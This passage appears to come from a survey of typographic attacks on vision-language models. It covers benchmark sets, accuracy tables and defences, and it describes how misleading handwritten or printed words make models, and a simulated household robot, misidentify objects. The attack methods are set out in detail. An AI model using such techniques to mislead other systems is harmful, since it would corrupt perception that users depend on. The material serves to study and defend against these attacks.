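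Researchers used early sets of this kind to test defences. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) built a filter that removes spelling information from an image's vector and keeps information about objects. They trained the filter only on images with software-added text, then tested it on photographs of objects with misleading words. CLIP's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%, so the filter also worked on text that a camera had captured.

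Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, tested the PAINT method in the same way. They trained a copy of CLIP on images with text added by software, then mixed the copy's weights with the original's to preserve the model's other abilities. Accuracy on their photographs of real text rose by 41 points.

### Four sets of photographs

| Set | Photographs | Objects | Attack words | Text in the scene |
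|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT (2022) | 110 | 89 | 87 | notes on objects |
| Materzyńska and colleagues (2022) | 180 | 20 | 8 | real text with objects |
| RTA-100 (2023) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | coloured tags on objects |
| SCAM (2025) | 1,162 | 660 | 206 | sticky notes beside objects |

Published descriptions of the second set disagree about its size. Materzyńska and colleagues give 180 images in their text but 200 in a caption, while Azuma and Matsui count 171 images and 19 objects. Azuma and Matsui probably left out one object, since 180 images of 20 objects and 171 images of 19 both come to nine per object. Nine would fit eight attack words plus one picture without any. The accuracies fit the same totals, since 49.4% is 89 of 180 pictures. If 20 of those pictures have no attack word, CLIP's accuracy on the other 160 could be as low as 43%.

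Azuma and Matsui made RTA-100 themselves. They wrote the name of one object on a tag, put the tag on a different object, such as "pen" on a frisbee, and photographed it with an iPhone from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. They list three "fonts" and four pen colours. The tags are probably handwritten in three styles, because they also describe writing on the tags and label the fonts only as bold, normal and italic.

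Azuma and Matsui compared three defences on these sets and on images with text added by software. The table shows accuracy in percent for a small version of CLIP. The last column shows their own defence, which puts an invented word before each category name.

| Test images | No defence | Spelling filter | PAINT method | Invented word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 43.3 | 77.8 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
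| PAINT | 50.0 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 63.6 |
| RTA-100 | 47.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Software-added text, average of ten sets | 34.6 | 37.4 | 49.9 | 44.2 |

The spelling filter gained 34.5 points on its inventors' photographs but only 5.5 and 10.4 on the other two sets. With only eight attack words, the inventors' set may be easier for any method to defend, not just their own. The invented word also gained 28.7 points there, far more than elsewhere. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with gains from the invented word of 29 points on that set, 7 on RTA-100 and 3 on PAINT, or about three of PAINT's 110 photographs.

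A defence's gain also depends on the model. The PAINT method gained 8 points on the PAINT photographs in Azuma and Matsui's test, while Ilharco and colleagues report a gain of 41 points. Ilharco and colleagues mostly used a larger CLIP model, and the two teams may also have trained on different images.

### SCAM's three versions of each photograph

Nine contributors, each with a different smartphone, took the photographs for *SCAM* in homes, shops and streets. Each picture shows an object beside one sticky note with a handwritten English word or phrase. One, for example, shows a clock with a note that reads "taxi". The words are unrelated to the objects, and some, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", would be relevant to a self-driving car.

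Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues then made two altered copies of each photograph. In the clean copy, NoSCAM, they covered the handwriting with the note's own colour. In the printed copy, SynthSCAM, they put the same word back in a standard font and the colour of the original ink. All three versions contain the note, so the model's errors can't come from the note hiding part of the scene. No version has a correct or irrelevant word, though, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm writing would do regardless of what it said.

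A contrastive model had to match each picture with either the object's name or the attack word. A generative model had to choose between the same two options, labelled (a) and (b) in random order. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

| Model | Clean | Handwritten | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (contrastive, from OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (contrastive, from Google) | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
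| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Across 99 contrastive models, handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points and printed text by 36. The twelve generative models in the published results lost an average of about 27 points to handwriting and 24 to printed text. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points to handwriting and 4.9 to printed text, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2 and 9.0. Losses vary widely between models, partly because of their training data and components, which a later section covers.

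On SCAM, the models got almost every clean picture right and had only two options, so nearly every new error is a switch to the attack word. The accuracy gap therefore nearly equals the attack success rate, which makes SCAM's scores easier to interpret than most.

The models also did worse when the note filled more of the picture. But a note looks larger when the photographer stands closer, which also changes how the object looks. TypoD provides better evidence about size because Cheng and colleagues changed the size of the letters without changing the photograph.

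### Can software-added text stand in for handwriting?

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that software-added text is a reliable substitute for real text in these tests. As part of their evidence, they counted the photographs on which the two kinds of text had the same effect. The next table gives the average count per model. Among contrastive models, it includes only those with over 90% accuracy on the clean pictures.

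| Which text made the model choose the attack word? | Contrastive models | Generative models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 648 | 741 |
| Printed only | 154 | 96 |
| Handwritten only | 18 | 124 |
| Both | 341 | 201 |

The two kinds of text led to the same result on 989 of 1,161 photographs (85%) for contrastive models and 942 of 1,162 (81%) for generative models. The totals differ by one because of rounding. An earlier version of *SCAM*, which included only seven generative models, reports 79% for them instead of 81%.

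Some of this agreement would occur by chance. The average contrastive model resists handwriting on roughly 69% of photographs and printed text on roughly 57%. If the two effects were unrelated, a model with those rates would give the same result for both kinds of text on about 53% of photographs. The equivalent figure for generative models is about 61%. Both figures are probably too low, because models that almost always or almost never resist the text give matching results more often by chance.

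When handwriting misled a contrastive model, printed text also misled it about 95% of the time. Printed text also misled these models on many photographs where handwriting did not, perhaps because clean printed letters are easier to read. A researcher who used only printed text would correctly find these models vulnerable but would overestimate the harm from handwriting by about 10 points.

For generative models, handwriting and printed text have similar effects on average, but they often mislead a model on different photographs. When handwriting misled a generative model, printed text misled it on the same photograph only 62% of the time, so printed text is a poor guide to whether a particular handwritten note will work. The effects can also differ considerably for a single model. Gemma 3 12B lost 47 points to handwriting but 34 to printed text.

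The twelve generative models rank in a similar order by loss on printed text and on handwriting, with a correlation of 0.94. Software-added text therefore seems good enough for deciding which of two models is more easily misled, unless their scores are close.

In Azuma and Matsui's comparison of defences, the PAINT method scored higher than the invented word on software-added text (49.9% to 44.2%) but lower on the three photographed sets (55.0% to 64.5% on average). The two kinds of test also had different objects and scenes, so the switch from software-added to real text may not have caused the reversal. Still, a team that tested only on software-added text would have picked the defence that did worse on real text.

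SCAM's printed words also differ from those in a typical COCO test because they sit on real paper. The comparison shows what happens when print replaces handwriting on a sticky note. It leaves untested whether a white word laid over a street scene has the same effect as a note stuck to a lamp post. A researcher could test this by printing the attack word on the clean copies, away from the note.

### A robot that picks up the sticker

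In all the tests above, the model only has to name an object. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested whether a misleading label could make a household robot pick up the wrong thing. The robot, rooms and stickers exist only in Habitat, a simulator of homes, so the results add no evidence about real ink or lighting. They do show how misreading a label can affect what the robot does next.

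The robot has to find a named object, pick it up and deliver it. Iranmanesh and Liu say that printed words do not fool the robot's original object detector, so they added CLIP's image encoder. This made the robot represent others that rely on such encoders to identify objects. The robot treats a detected item as the goal if CLIP rates its similarity to the goal's name above 0.28. Without stickers, ordinary objects scored 0.17 to 0.25 and the real goals 0.28 to 0.30. A sticker with the goal's name scored about as high as the goal itself.

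Iranmanesh and Liu placed one such sticker closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. Without stickers, the robot completed the whole task in only 10 of 1,199 trials. In another 49, it failed only at the last step, putting the object down. The researchers repeated those 59 trials with a sticker, and the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them, or 67.8%. It picked up the sticker in 37 trials and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three.

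The robot keeps a map of where it has seen each object, and the false label stays on the map. In several trials, the robot saw the sticker, went on exploring and later came back for it. A test based on single photographs, whether new or reused, can't capture this kind of delayed error.

The success rate of 40 out of 59 applies to one modified robot on a selected 5% of the trials. Iranmanesh and Liu call it an exact figure because they tested every trial that met their criteria. As an estimate for other rooms and objects, it has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. They also chose positions that made the stickers easy to see, so a sticker in a random place would probably work less often.

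### How precise the scores are

If a model gets a share p of N independent photographs right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points for PAINT's 110 photographs and 3 points for SCAM's 1,162. A 5-point difference between two models on PAINT could easily be due to chance. The margin is smaller when accuracy is close to 100%. For GPT-4o on SCAM's handwritten notes, it is about 1 point.

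Several photographs of the same object provide less information than the same number of photographs of different objects. If a model mistakes a mug for the object named on its label, it will probably make the same kind of mistake when that mug has a different label. When each object appears in m photographs and the results for the same object have a correlation of ρ, the margin of error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). No one seems to have measured ρ for these sets, so the last column below uses an invented value of 0.3.

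| Set | Photographs per object | Margin if all are independent | Margin if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT | 1.2 | 9.3 points | 9.7 points |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 9.0 | 7.3 points | 13.5 points |
| RTA-100 | 10.0 | 3.1 points | 6.0 points |
| SCAM | 1.8 | 2.9 points | 3.2 points |

By this estimate, the 180 photographs of 20 objects are less informative than PAINT's 110 photographs of 89 objects. SCAM's advantage over RTA-100 also comes more from its variety of objects than from its 162 extra photographs. However, each of SCAM's attack words appears on between five and six photographs on average, which the table does not show.

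Reused photographs largely solve both problems. Ten thousand COCO photographs would give a margin of error of 1 percentage point, and most would show different individual objects. But COCO labels only 80 categories, compared with SCAM's 660 object names, so a large COCO test can measure an average precisely and still miss many kinds of object.

### What a sticky note leaves out

RTA-100 and SCAM have text only on paper tags or notes. People more often see writing on packaging, shop signs, clothes and screens, where it is part of the object. A model may have learned to treat a sticky note as a comment about the thing next to it, or it may give more weight to a proper sign. Software can paint words onto any surface in a reused photograph, as SceneTAP does, but the result only imitates a real sign.

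SCAM's attack words are all in English, which Westerhoff and colleagues list as a limitation. With reused photographs, software can easily print "dog" in Arabic or Hindi on the same picture. It can also print new words on the blank notes in SCAM's clean copies, although the text would no longer be handwritten.

SCAM's unrelated words probably make it an easy test, and the same approach could replace them. In experiments by Qraitem and colleagues, a wrong class similar to the true one lowered GPT-4V's accuracy far more than a random one did. Someone trying to mislead a model about a clock would also be more likely to write "compass" than "taxi". COCO question sets such as A-OKVQA already include plausible wrong answers, so reusing photographs removes this limit too.

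The two-answer limit comes from the test format, so switching to COCO photographs doesn't remove it. TypoD also offers only two options. RTA-100 uses new photographs but offers more, because Azuma and Matsui made the model choose among the names of all the objects and tags. In ordinary use, a person asks what is in the picture without suggesting "clock" or "taxi", and a model may be less likely to give the attack word when it isn't listed as an option.

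SCAM's questions are easy, as the near-perfect scores on clean pictures show. GPT-4o got only about six of the 1,162 wrong, so the test only shows what happens when a note contradicts something obvious. A model may rely on text much more when the picture makes the answer less obvious. On TypoD, GPT-4o lost much more accuracy on the reasoning questions than on object names. Researchers can avoid this limit by reusing existing photographs and choosing harder questions about counting, colours or everyday knowledge.

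### When researchers choose both the picture and the trap

The SCAM researchers chose the objects, words and note positions. They may have preferred scenes in which a note was easy to read, or tried a combination on a model before keeping it, though nothing in their description suggests the latter. Azuma and Matsui left less room for such choices in RTA-100 by picking the lettering style, tag colour and pen colour at random in advance.

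*MVI-Bench* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows how selection can affect scores on an image set made by researchers. Its 624 pairs of pictures contain visual traps, such as stools that look like mushrooms, reflections in mirrors and partly hidden objects, instead of misleading text. Each pair has a misleading picture and a similar normal one, usually an edited copy without the trap, and the same four-option question is used for both.

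Chen and colleagues started with 789 pairs and tested two small models on them. They called a pair easy if both models got both pictures right, and they kept only some of the easy pairs. This makes the test better at distinguishing between models, but it also widens the accuracy gap between normal and misleading pictures. Suppose a stronger model scores 90% on the normal pictures and 60% on the misleading ones in the final set. If it would also have got all 165 discarded pairs right, its scores on the original set would be about 92% and 68%, a gap of 24 points instead of 30.

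The traps were still difficult for the 18 models the researchers tested. GPT-5-Chat's accuracy fell from 90% to 61% on visual illusions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 87% to 55% on mirror reflections. The discarded pairs are unlikely to explain drops of this size, but they make the exact numbers a poor estimate of how often such traps would cause errors on ordinary pictures.

Results can also depend on which picture in each pair the researchers edited. About 76% of the normal pictures in MVI-Bench are edited copies, while the misleading ones are untouched or computer-generated. In SCAM, the clean pictures are also the edited ones, but in a COCO overlay test the attacked pictures are. If editing itself makes a picture slightly harder to recognise, the measured gap between clean and attacked scores will be a little too small in SCAM and a little too large in the COCO test. SCAM's clean scores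 are so high that the effect there must be tiny.

Reusing existing photographs solves only part of this problem. The Flickr users who took COCO's pictures weren't trying to mislead a model, but a researcher still chooses which pictures to keep and what text to print on them. Some question sets, such as A-OKVQA, have also been filtered in a similar way. Drawing photographs at random and using a fixed rule to pick the attack words leaves the least room for such choices.

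### Text that people can read and models miss

Researchers can also make images that no photograph collection would contain. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which two phrases occupy the same space. Thin, sharp outlines form one phrase, such as "SORRY ROBOT", and soft shading forms the other, such as "HAPPY HUMAN". Ten people and six recent models tried to read both.

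| Text and image size | People, percent read exactly | Models, percent read exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines, 512 × 512 pixels | 99.7 | 80.3 to 99.7 |
| Shading, 512 × 512 pixels | 96.3 | 0 to 1.0 |
| Outlines, 64 × 64 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Shading, 64 × 64 pixels | 98.7 | 93.7 to 100 |

The models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, almost never read the shaded phrase in the larger images, even when the prompt told them exactly how to look for it. Shrinking the images blurred the outlines away, and the models then read the shading almost perfectly. They could therefore recognise the shaded letters, but not when sharp outlines lay on top.

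Researchers usually judge by eye whether the text added to a photograph is legible, but a model may not read it the same way. A person may see two pieces of text where the model reads only one, especially if the added word crosses a sign already in the photograph. The model could also read fine print that a person overlooks. Asking the model to transcribe all the text in each image would catch many of these cases.

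İncidelen and colleagues tested one style of lettering, only in English, and each person read just a fifth of the images. Results may differ for stamps and watermarks on real documents. COCO photographs can't remove these limits, because they rarely contain two superimposed phrases with a known transcription. Software could print such phrases on the photographs in many styles, but another composed set without photographs would work equally well.

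### What happens after release

New photographs rule out memorised answers only until developers can train models on them. OpenAI released the original CLIP in 2021, before any of the four photographed sets appeared, so memorisation cannot explain its scores on them. Later models may have been trained on the pictures. SCAM is on Hugging Face, a public site for data and models, along with the correct answers. A model trained on it could learn that the sticky note is always wrong, and would then appear robust without handling other misleading text any better.

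Repeated use of a test set can distort results even if the model never changes. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for CLIP on four typographic test sets, and earlier teams had tuned or compared their own defences on some of the same kinds of images. If every team tries several versions of a method and publishes the one that scores best, the published gains will gradually become larger than the real ones. The risk is greatest for small sets, because a few photographs can decide which version scores best.

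Switching to COCO or Visual Genome makes exposure worse, since those photographs have been public for about a decade or more. A better remedy is to keep part of a new set private and photograph replacements from time to time. SCAM's method is cheap enough for this because it needs only sticky notes, a phone and someone to label the pictures.

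## Should a model ignore text in an image?

A model that couldn't read would do well on TypoD or SCAM, because the misleading word would mean nothing to it and its accuracy gap would be close to zero. A defence that stopped a model from reading would score well for the same reason. Liu and colleagues, for example, report that their defence for CLIP improves object classification under attack by as much as 46.9% and reduces general image perception by at most 1%. A model could achieve both results without being able to read a road sign.

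Waseda and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions about one street scene. The model has to disregard a misleading word to say whether a car can proceed, but it has to read the sign to give the speed limit. A model that ignores all text gets the first answer right and has to guess the second. The researchers call the missing ability selective text use, which means reading text in an image when the question calls for it and disregarding it otherwise. In December 2025 they released RIO-Bench (Read-or-Ignore Benchmark) to measure it.

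### One scene and two kinds of question

RIO-Bench tests both reading and resistance to misleading text on the same photograph, with and without added text. If the two tests used different scenes, a difference between their scores could come from the pictures.

| Question | Nothing added | Misleading text added |
|---|---|---|
| "Which object is present in the image?" | Recognise the object | Recognise the object and disregard the added word |
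| "What number is on the sign?" | Read the sign | Read the sign and disregard the added number |

This design needs photographs in which people have labeled both the objects and the writing. TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in everyday scenes, takes its photographs from Open Images, a large collection with object labels. Waseda and colleagues kept one text question per photograph and wrote an object question to go with it, which gave them 21,953 photographs for training and 3,166 for testing. The same design could work on COCO photographs. These have object labels, and COCO-Text adds labels for writing, but the design would also need questions about that writing.

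RIO-Bench grades its wrong answers by difficulty, using the tree in which Open Images arranges its labels. If the right answer is "traffic sign", a hard wrong answer is another street item, such as "fire hydrant". A medium one, such as "house", is farther away in the tree, and an easy one, such as "boy", is farther still. Every multiple-choice question offers the right answer and one wrong answer from each level. The attack word is always one of the three wrong options.

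Software prints the attack word in letters 24 to 32 pixels high, in one of eight colours, at a random place that doesn't overlap existing writing. For the text questions, the language model Llama-3 generates a misleading answer, such as "Go" where the sign reads "Stop". The software divides the photograph into a grid and ranks the cells by their distance from the writing that contains the answer. It never uses the nearest third, because a person might not be able to tell which text the question refers to. It prints the word in the middle third for the hard version and in the farthest third for the easy one.

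Some of the published examples pair a question with the wrong answers. In one, the question "what kind of beer is this?" appears with a picture of a watch, and the accepted answers are times such as 5:41. This is probably a copying mistake in the figures, because two models scored above 80% on reading, which would have been impossible if many questions in the test had this fault.

### Scoring an open answer

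RIO-Bench also asks the object question without options: "What objects can be seen in the image?" To score the reply, CLIP's text encoder compares it with the names of all the object classes and picks the five closest. With Y for the classes that are really in the picture and a for the attack word,

score = [at least one class in Y is among the five] − [a is among the five],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A reply therefore earns 1, 0 or −1, and the published scores are averages multiplied by 100.

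The subtraction penalises a model that lists both the real object and the printed one, but it can also penalise a correct reply. If the model answers "mug" and the attack word is "jug", "jug" may be among the five closest names just because the words are related. This seems to happen often. After training against these attacks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 99.2% of the hard multiple-choice questions right but scored only 44.2 on the hard open ones, compared with 59.3 on the easy open ones. The low score for hard words is probably due more to the scoring rule than to the model, so the multiple-choice results are a better guide to how often the text misleads the model.

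### Results without a defence

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six models without any defence. "Easy" and "hard" describe how similar the attack word is to the right answer. The last column averages the two distances.

| Model | Objects, clean | Objects, easy word | Objects, hard word | Reading, clean | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5 | 75.9 | 71.5 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
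| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5 | 70.2 | 66.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9 | 71.5 | 58.0 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1 | 76.8 | 66.2 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 95.5 | 63.4 | 53.3 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1 | 56.0 | 44.9 | 72.3 | 66.3 |

Misleading text lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on object questions from 96.9% to 65.9%, averaged over the three levels of similarity. More similar words misled every model more often, as Qraitem and colleagues had found with pets and cars. Misleading text harmed reading less, with an accuracy gap of 4 to 10 points.

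LLaVA-1.5-7B had the smallest average gap on object questions, about 20 points, so a test with only object questions would rank it as the most robust of the six models. It was also the worst at reading text. Better reading doesn't necessarily make a model easier to mislead, though. Qwen3-VL read text far better than LLaVA-1.5-13B, but both had gaps of about 24 points.

Larger models were not reliably harder to mislead either. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) used the same object questions to test a defence. Without the defence, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 70.1% under attack, close to the 72.4% that Waseda and colleagues measured, while the 30-billion-parameter version averaged 65.0%. InternVL3.5 also did worse with 14 billion parameters (53.1%) than with 8 billion (58.2%).

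### Three defences

Waseda and colleagues compared three ways of making models more resistant to misleading text. The first changes only the prompt, using TypoD's instructions to describe the picture before answering. The second, ignore-text training, fine-tunes the model on 16,000 object questions about attacked images. The third, read-or-ignore training, uses the same number of examples, half object questions and half text questions, all with misleading text. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B this way took 2.5 hours on one H100 processor.

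The next table shows each defence's average accuracy on attacked object questions and its accuracy on clean text questions, in percent.

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-13B, objects | LLaVA-1.5-13B, reading | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, objects | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reading | Llama-3.2-11B, objects | Llama-3.2-11B, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 54.5 | 65.9 | 84.6 | 59.2 | 65.5 |
| Prompt | 78.7 | 50.5 | 76.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
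| Ignore-text training | 97.6 | 15.3 | 99.0 | 80.9 | 98.8 | 58.5 |
| Read-or-ignore training | 97.0 | 53.2 | 98.5 | 84.3 | 98.6 | 81.3 |

The prompt recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and it lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy on attacked objects from 72.4% to 64.0%. It also doubled the time needed to answer. Because the prompt tells the model to concentrate on visual features, some loss of reading ability is to be expected.

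Both kinds of training nearly eliminated errors on object questions about images with misleading text, but they affected reading very differently. Ignore-text training reduced LLaVA-1.5-13B's reading score from 54.5% to 15.3%, while read-or-ignore training left it at 53.2%. A test with only object questions would have missed this difference and ranked ignore-text training slightly higher.

Ignore-text training lowered Qwen2.5-VL's reading score by less than 4 points and SmolVLM's by almost 37. Waseda and colleagues interpret the losses as models learning to ignore text. The models may instead have learned to answer every question with the name of an object, since every training question called for one. In one published example, LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked what a monitor is called. The right answer was "iMac", which is written on the monitor. After ignore-text training, the model replied "computer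 monitor", even though it was still attending to the written name.

Results on other datasets also suggest that narrow training caused some of the damage. On TypoD's clean images, which contain no misleading text, ignore-text training lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 94.9% to 45.6%. On the object part it fell to 28.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the model may have stopped giving valid answers. After the same training, Llama-3.2 got worse at reading signs and labels in photographs, but its average score on diagrams, charts, documents and infographics rose from 53.6% to 64.5%, which would not have happened if it had lost the ability to read.

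Training another copy on clean object questions would help separate the two explanations. If its reading fell just as far, the cause would be the narrow training rather than the misleading text. Llama-3.2's reading score rose by almost 16 points after read-or-ignore training, but that may be because the training gave it practice with TextVQA's questions and short answers. On the documents and charts, read-or-ignore training barely changed Qwen2.5-VL's average, from 85.1% to 84.7%, and lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 32.7% to 30.2%.

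### Which part of the model had to change

To find where the improvement came from, Waseda and colleagues repeated read-or-ignore training while changing only the vision encoder or only the language model. The table gives percentage accuracy on attacked object questions and clean text questions.

| Part trained | LLaVA-1.5-7B, objects | LLaVA-1.5-7B, reading | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, objects | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reading |
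|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 49.5 | 65.9 | 84.6 |
| Vision encoder | 83.8 | 41.7 | 62.3 | 84.6 |
| Language model | 97.8 | 50.5 | 98.5 | 83.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 53.3 | 98.5 | 84.3 |

Training the language model alone worked almost as well as training it together with the encoder. Training only the encoder made LLaVA-1.5 somewhat harder to mislead but worse at reading, and made Qwen2.5-VL slightly easier to mislead. A simple explanation is that only the language model receives the question, so it can treat the text differently each time, while the encoder can only weaken text for every question or for none.

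These results don't rule out that changing the encoder could help. Qwen2.5-VL's reading scores were identical before and after encoder training, on both clean and attacked images, so the training may have changed the encoder very little. Longer or stronger training might have done more, at least for object questions.

Liu and colleagues looked in the image encoder for attention heads that concentrate on text, and switched them off without any training. Attention heads are units that pass information between parts of an image. In one version of CLIP used on its own, switching these heads off raised accuracy on the RTA-100 photographs from 53.4% to 76.2%. The same approach produced average gains of only 0.0 to 1.7 points in seven generative models on RIO-Bench's object questions. The method was designed for an encoder that summarizes the image in one special vector. Many generative models lack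 this vector, so the researchers used the first image vector instead and may have missed some of the relevant heads.

### When misleading text makes the question easier

After ignore-text training, all six models scored higher on images with hard attack words than on the same images without them. Qwen2.5-VL answered 98.4% of the questions correctly on the clean images and 99.7% on the attacked ones, or about 51 and 10 errors out of 3,166. Even if the two sets of errors had no question in common, chance would produce a split this uneven less than one time in a million. After read-or-ignore training, four of the six models also scored higher with the hard attack words.

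The models may have learned to reject whichever option is printed on the image. In every training example with options, the printed word was one of the wrong answers, so rejecting it never ruled out the right one. A hard attack word is the wrong option most similar to the right answer, so rejecting it removes the model's most likely mistake, while rejecting an easy word hardly helps. Qwen2.5-VL's scores fit this explanation, rising from 98.5% with easy words to 98.7% with medium ones and 99.7% with hard ones.

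TypoD's questions have only two options, so a model that rejects the printed one is left with the right answer. Waseda and colleagues tested their trained models on TypoD too. The next table shows clean and attacked accuracy, in percent, on its counting questions and on its reasoning questions, which use COCO photographs.

| Model and training | Counting, clean | Counting, attacked | Reasoning, clean | Reasoning, attacked |
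|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, none | 80.8 | 69.2 | 83.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ignore-text | 91.1 | 95.5 | 85.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, read-or-ignore | 94.2 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 97.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, read-or-ignore | 75.8 | 87.1 | 80.8 | 87.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, read-or-ignore | 78.7 | 48.2 | 86.3 | 54.9 |

The first row is a rare result for a 2025 model on TypoD's plain overlays. Qwen2.5-VL's largest loss of accuracy was 24.4 points, on the COCO reasoning questions, where GPT-4o also lost the most. After training, the wrong answers printed on those photographs apparently helped Qwen2.5-VL. A "7" printed on a picture of four boats should help a model count the boats only if the model has learned that the printed number is always wrong. LLaVA-1.5-13B did not benefit from the printed answers on TypoD, so not every model seems to have applied what it learned to new images.

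These scores are only indirect evidence that the models reject printed options. The models might also do better on attacked images because every image in ignore-text training had added text, which made clean images slightly unfamiliar. Testing the models on images with the correct answer printed on them would distinguish the two explanations.

| What the model does with the printed option | Effect of printing a wrong option | Effect of printing the correct option |
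|---|---|---|
| Follows it | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises |
| Disregards it | Little change | Little change |
| Rejects it | Accuracy may rise | Accuracy falls sharply |

RIO-Bench has no images with the correct answer added. The difference between ignoring text and rejecting it would matter outside the test, because most writing in ordinary scenes is true. A model that rejects what it reads might do worse on a photo of a bakery with "bakery" over the door than on one with no sign.

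### Video captions that agree with the picture

VisualTextTrap, the video test that Qi and colleagues released in April 2026, does include true text, so it can detect this habit. Its samples come from the video question sets LLaVA-Video, VideoMME and TemporalBench. The questions cover objects, actions, positions and the order of events.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the false statements, and the benchmark grades each on a five-level scale of how strongly it conflicts with the video, from an irrelevant detail to a complete reversal, such as left for right. Fifteen people in five groups checked the labels by majority vote. The table shows the models' percentage of correct answers when the text contradicted the video.

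| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 50.2 | 42.6 | 26.7 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 49.7 | 38.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.8 | 28.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the new defence | 77.1 | 42.6 | 52.7 |

On TemporalBench, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the answer in the false text 87.9% of the time, and these were its only errors.

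The defence, VTHM-MoE, runs two frozen copies of Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder, one adapted for reading text and one for the scene. It compares their outputs and sends the parts that conflict to one of four added modules, each trained for a different kind of question. The researchers trained these modules on more than 7,000 samples from LLaVA-Video, so the 49-point gain on LLaVA-Video may partly come from training on similar videos. The gain was 41 points on TemporalBench and only 14 on VideoMME.

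Qi and colleagues report that the defence also improved accuracy when the text agreed with the video, which is evidence against the model simply rejecting all text. The comparison uses only 389 groups of samples across nine kinds of question, or about 43 per kind, so the results for any one kind could be off by as much as 15 points. Agreeing text is also a weaker test than RIO-Bench's reading questions, because it repeats what the video already shows, and a model that ignored it could still answer correctly.

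The exact scores need caution because the paper gives different figures for some of them. It reports Gemini's loss of accuracy on VideoMME as 15.3 points in one place and 0.7 in another. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on VideoMME with contradicting text is 28.4% in one place and 7.1% in another. The figures may come from different subsets of the videos. The large differences between models are more believable than any single score, and Gemini's lead over the undefended open models holds on all three sources.

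### Replacing suspicious text

Only someone who can change a model's weights can train it. QuISE, the defence that Lu and colleagues published in August 2026, changes the image instead, so it also works with models available only through a company's service. It is based on their finding that text irrelevant to the question hardly affects the answer.

For each question, QuISE has the model pick out any text in the image that might influence its answer. Separate software finds that text and erases it. The model then approves two replacements unrelated to the question or the picture, and an image editor paints each into its own copy of the image. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer for the original image.

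QuISE compares the model's answers on two copies of the image, with different words in each, so that the model can still answer questions about the text. If the question is what a sign says, the two answers should differ, and QuISE goes back to the original image. If the question is what animal is in the picture, the answers should agree despite the different words.

Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked images from SCAM, SceneTAP and Qraitem and colleagues' self-generated attacks. Across four models, it corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors the attacks caused, and made 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that were right under attack wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 46.8% to 78.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 72.7% to 85.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. A defence that only changed the prompt corrected at most 29.2% of the errors.

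With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL improved most on self-generated attacks, from 17.1% to 63.7%, though it still failed on more than a third of them. These attacks made up more than half of the attacked images. If the four groups of images had equal weight, the model's average gain would be about 21 points instead of 31.

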